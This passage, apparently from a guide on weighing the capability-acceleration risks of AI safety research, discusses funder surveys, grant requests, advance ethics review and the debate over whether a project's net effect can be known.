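Open Philanthropy faced a similar decision in 2023, when it planned to fund tests of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. The staff member in charge expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed this. To guard against the unilateralist's curse, she sent a survey to 47 experienced people who worked on AI risk. Of the 30 who replied, 25 thought the plan was good or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned towards bad.

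Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, only 18 of the 47 would have been against the plan, less than a majority. But 80,000 Hours's standard is whether a significant minority is opposed, and 18 would be one, so the survey is less conclusive by that standard. In the comments, Soares, who had no idea whether the plan was good, feared that evaluations would give people a false sense of security. Another respondent thought funding small training runs was probably good but a $5 million run on game environments would be bad, which suggests that the design mattered more to him than the general idea.

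A critic later pointed out that at least two of the resulting grants went to professors who also develop agents. One grant, of about $1 million, funded a software engineering test at Princeton. People who can test agents, like Mechanize's founders, can often help build them too.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited benchmarks similar to the one in the example. It asked for tasks relevant to catastrophic risks, including automated AI research, that would take leading experts days or longer. Anyone publishing a benchmark was to keep a representative set of tasks private, so that researchers could compare scores on public and private tasks. Five public tasks would be too few for that comparison, so the team in the example would have to publish more or propose another check. Open Philanthropy also offered to fund guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities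 into targets, but none of its five necessary criteria for a benchmark covered the benchmark's own downside risks.

In a *Request for Proposals* that closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) offered $8–10 million for AI tools that help people forecast and reason. It acknowledged that such projects could speed up the development of AI capabilities by producing training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged the overall effect more likely to be good because the sums were modest and the tools served particular tasks, and it tried to define the scope so as not to encourage agentic or deceptive abilities. It also hoped that public scores for qualities such as truthfulness would make developers compete to improve them.

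Other funders set different limits. The Foresight Institute, which spends about $5 million a year on AI safety grants, invites proposals for open-source agents that automate key parts of scientific research, including designing and running experiments. A team worried about automated AI research might consider the same tool harmful. *Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, requires proposals to include at least a one-page summary, the researchers' CVs, details of their organisation and a contact address, but not a separate statement of risks.

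A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on catastrophic risks, has described a less formal practice. Speaking for himself, he wrote that he and his colleagues were conscious of capability spillovers but weighed them against other aims. He left most alignment proposals to colleagues with more technical knowledge, though he tried to flag any downside risks he saw. The risks he remembered flagging were more about applicants' conduct than capabilities. The fund hadn't tracked harm from its past grants well and couldn't have named its ten worst grants, although it was working on this. Without a record of past harm, a funder can't check whether harms it gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time.

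*Catastrophe Unveiled*, a draft proposal for AI Safety Camp by Yuqi Sun, shows what an applicant may write about risk. The project would develop an efficient way to make AI agents display rare and possibly catastrophic behaviour, so that researchers can study it. In a two-sentence section on risks and downsides, Sun writes that the work could reveal weaknesses that help attackers, and that easier access to rare behaviours could increase misuse "if not carefully managed".

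The draft identifies a real harm but doesn't estimate it or explain how the team would manage it. Elsewhere in the draft, the team promises an open-source repository with the method and datasets of the behaviours, which an attacker would want. The organisers could ask the applicant on their call whether developers would get the results first, and whether the most dangerous examples need to be released at all.

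### Whether advance review changes research

The best evidence comes from a one-year trial at Stanford University with a programme that funds AI research, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and society review*. Applicants had to complete a review of their project's risks to society and ways to reduce them before they could receive the money. The review took place in rounds, so researchers could respond to the review panel's concerns.

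According to Stanford University, all the researchers surveyed were willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design. The margin of error runs from 37% to 77%, which fits about 15 of 26 people reporting an influence.

This is encouraging, but the 58% comes from researchers judging the effect on their own work, and even a small change of wording could count as an influence, so it is not the share of projects that changed. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of different people in the research, dual use and representation in data. Only dual use is close to the harms in the worked example, so the trial is weak evidence about reviews of acceleration. A review also takes work to run. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, has changed the process since 2020 and mentions administrative challenges in setting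 up a review.

In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tried a lighter approach and asked authors to include a statement of broader impact in their papers. Authors usually write this statement after doing the research, so, like an X-Risk Sheet filled in at the end, it comes too late to change the project. Stanford reviewed projects before funding them, when their designs were still easy to change.

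### Can anyone know the sign?

Some people doubt that anyone can tell whether a project's overall effect will be good or bad. MichaelStJules (2021) raised this problem for s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*. Safety work makes human extinction less likely, but some futures where humanity survives could contain vast suffering. An AI with goals unrelated to people might have no reason to create minds that suffer, while one with nearly the right goals might create many minds and treat them badly.

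He quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who reported that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention, he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". Muehlhauser therefore mostly supported creating knowledge and training talented people. This can still do harm, since some of those people may go on to build more capable systems.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who declared his own interest in the question, thought this too pessimistic. He compared two equally skilled teams about to play a new board game, one of which studies the rules for an hour while the other watches television. The first team gets no feedback and may form bad plans, but Byrnes would still bet on it. He also pointed out that Muehlhauser worked mostly on governance. Byrnes would expect uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms to be more common there than in technical research.

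Byrnes argued that some technical publications do good on some plausible views and no harm on any, while others do good on some views and harm on others. He thought most technical work was of the first kind, but MichaelStJules thought very little of it was. Byrnes also argued that only a comparably clear and specific harm should outweigh a clear and specific benefit, and that researchers must try hard to find such harms.

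Byrnes is right that a vague possibility of harm is a poor reason to drop a project, because there are equally vague possibilities of good. MichaelStJules objects that we can't assume these cancel out, and that in AI there are often specific stories on both sides. The benchmark is such a case, since reasonable people could get +0.24 or −0.36. Byrnes also suggests looking for changes that remove the harm and keep the benefit. This won't work for every project, but the pilot does it well enough for both the team and its reviewer to support it.

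Another response is to fund many different projects. The grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund doubts that any action has much more than a 60–70% chance of being good for the long-term future. If a funder makes 100 independent grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, the total has about a 97% chance of being positive. But he warns that one terrible grant can wipe out the gains from all the others, and that grants often rely on the same assumptions. If a funder underestimates the harm of acceleration, many of its grants may turn out badly together.

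### Beginners

An eight-step assessment could discourage newcomers, who Nanda thinks already worry too much about advancing capabilities. A simple calculation supports this view. If a first project has a 0.1% chance of saving developers two days, and a quarter of that gain remains, the expected acceleration is 0.0005 days, or about 43 seconds.

Most beginners therefore need only ask two quick questions. Could anything they run reach other people's computers? Will they release something that a stranger could misuse straight away? Inexperience doesn't make these harms smaller, because an agent that reaches other computers can do the same damage whoever started it. A beginner who answers yes to either question should talk to someone more experienced before starting. Often, disconnecting a machine or keeping a file private will be enough for the project to go ahead.

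Organisers of training programmes have more reason to worry. Two thousand such projects would bring powerful AI forward by about a day in total, and a few of them might carry much larger risks than the rest. Organisers can ask every project lead for a short section on risks, as AI Safety Camp does, and use the answers to find the few projects that need a full assessment.
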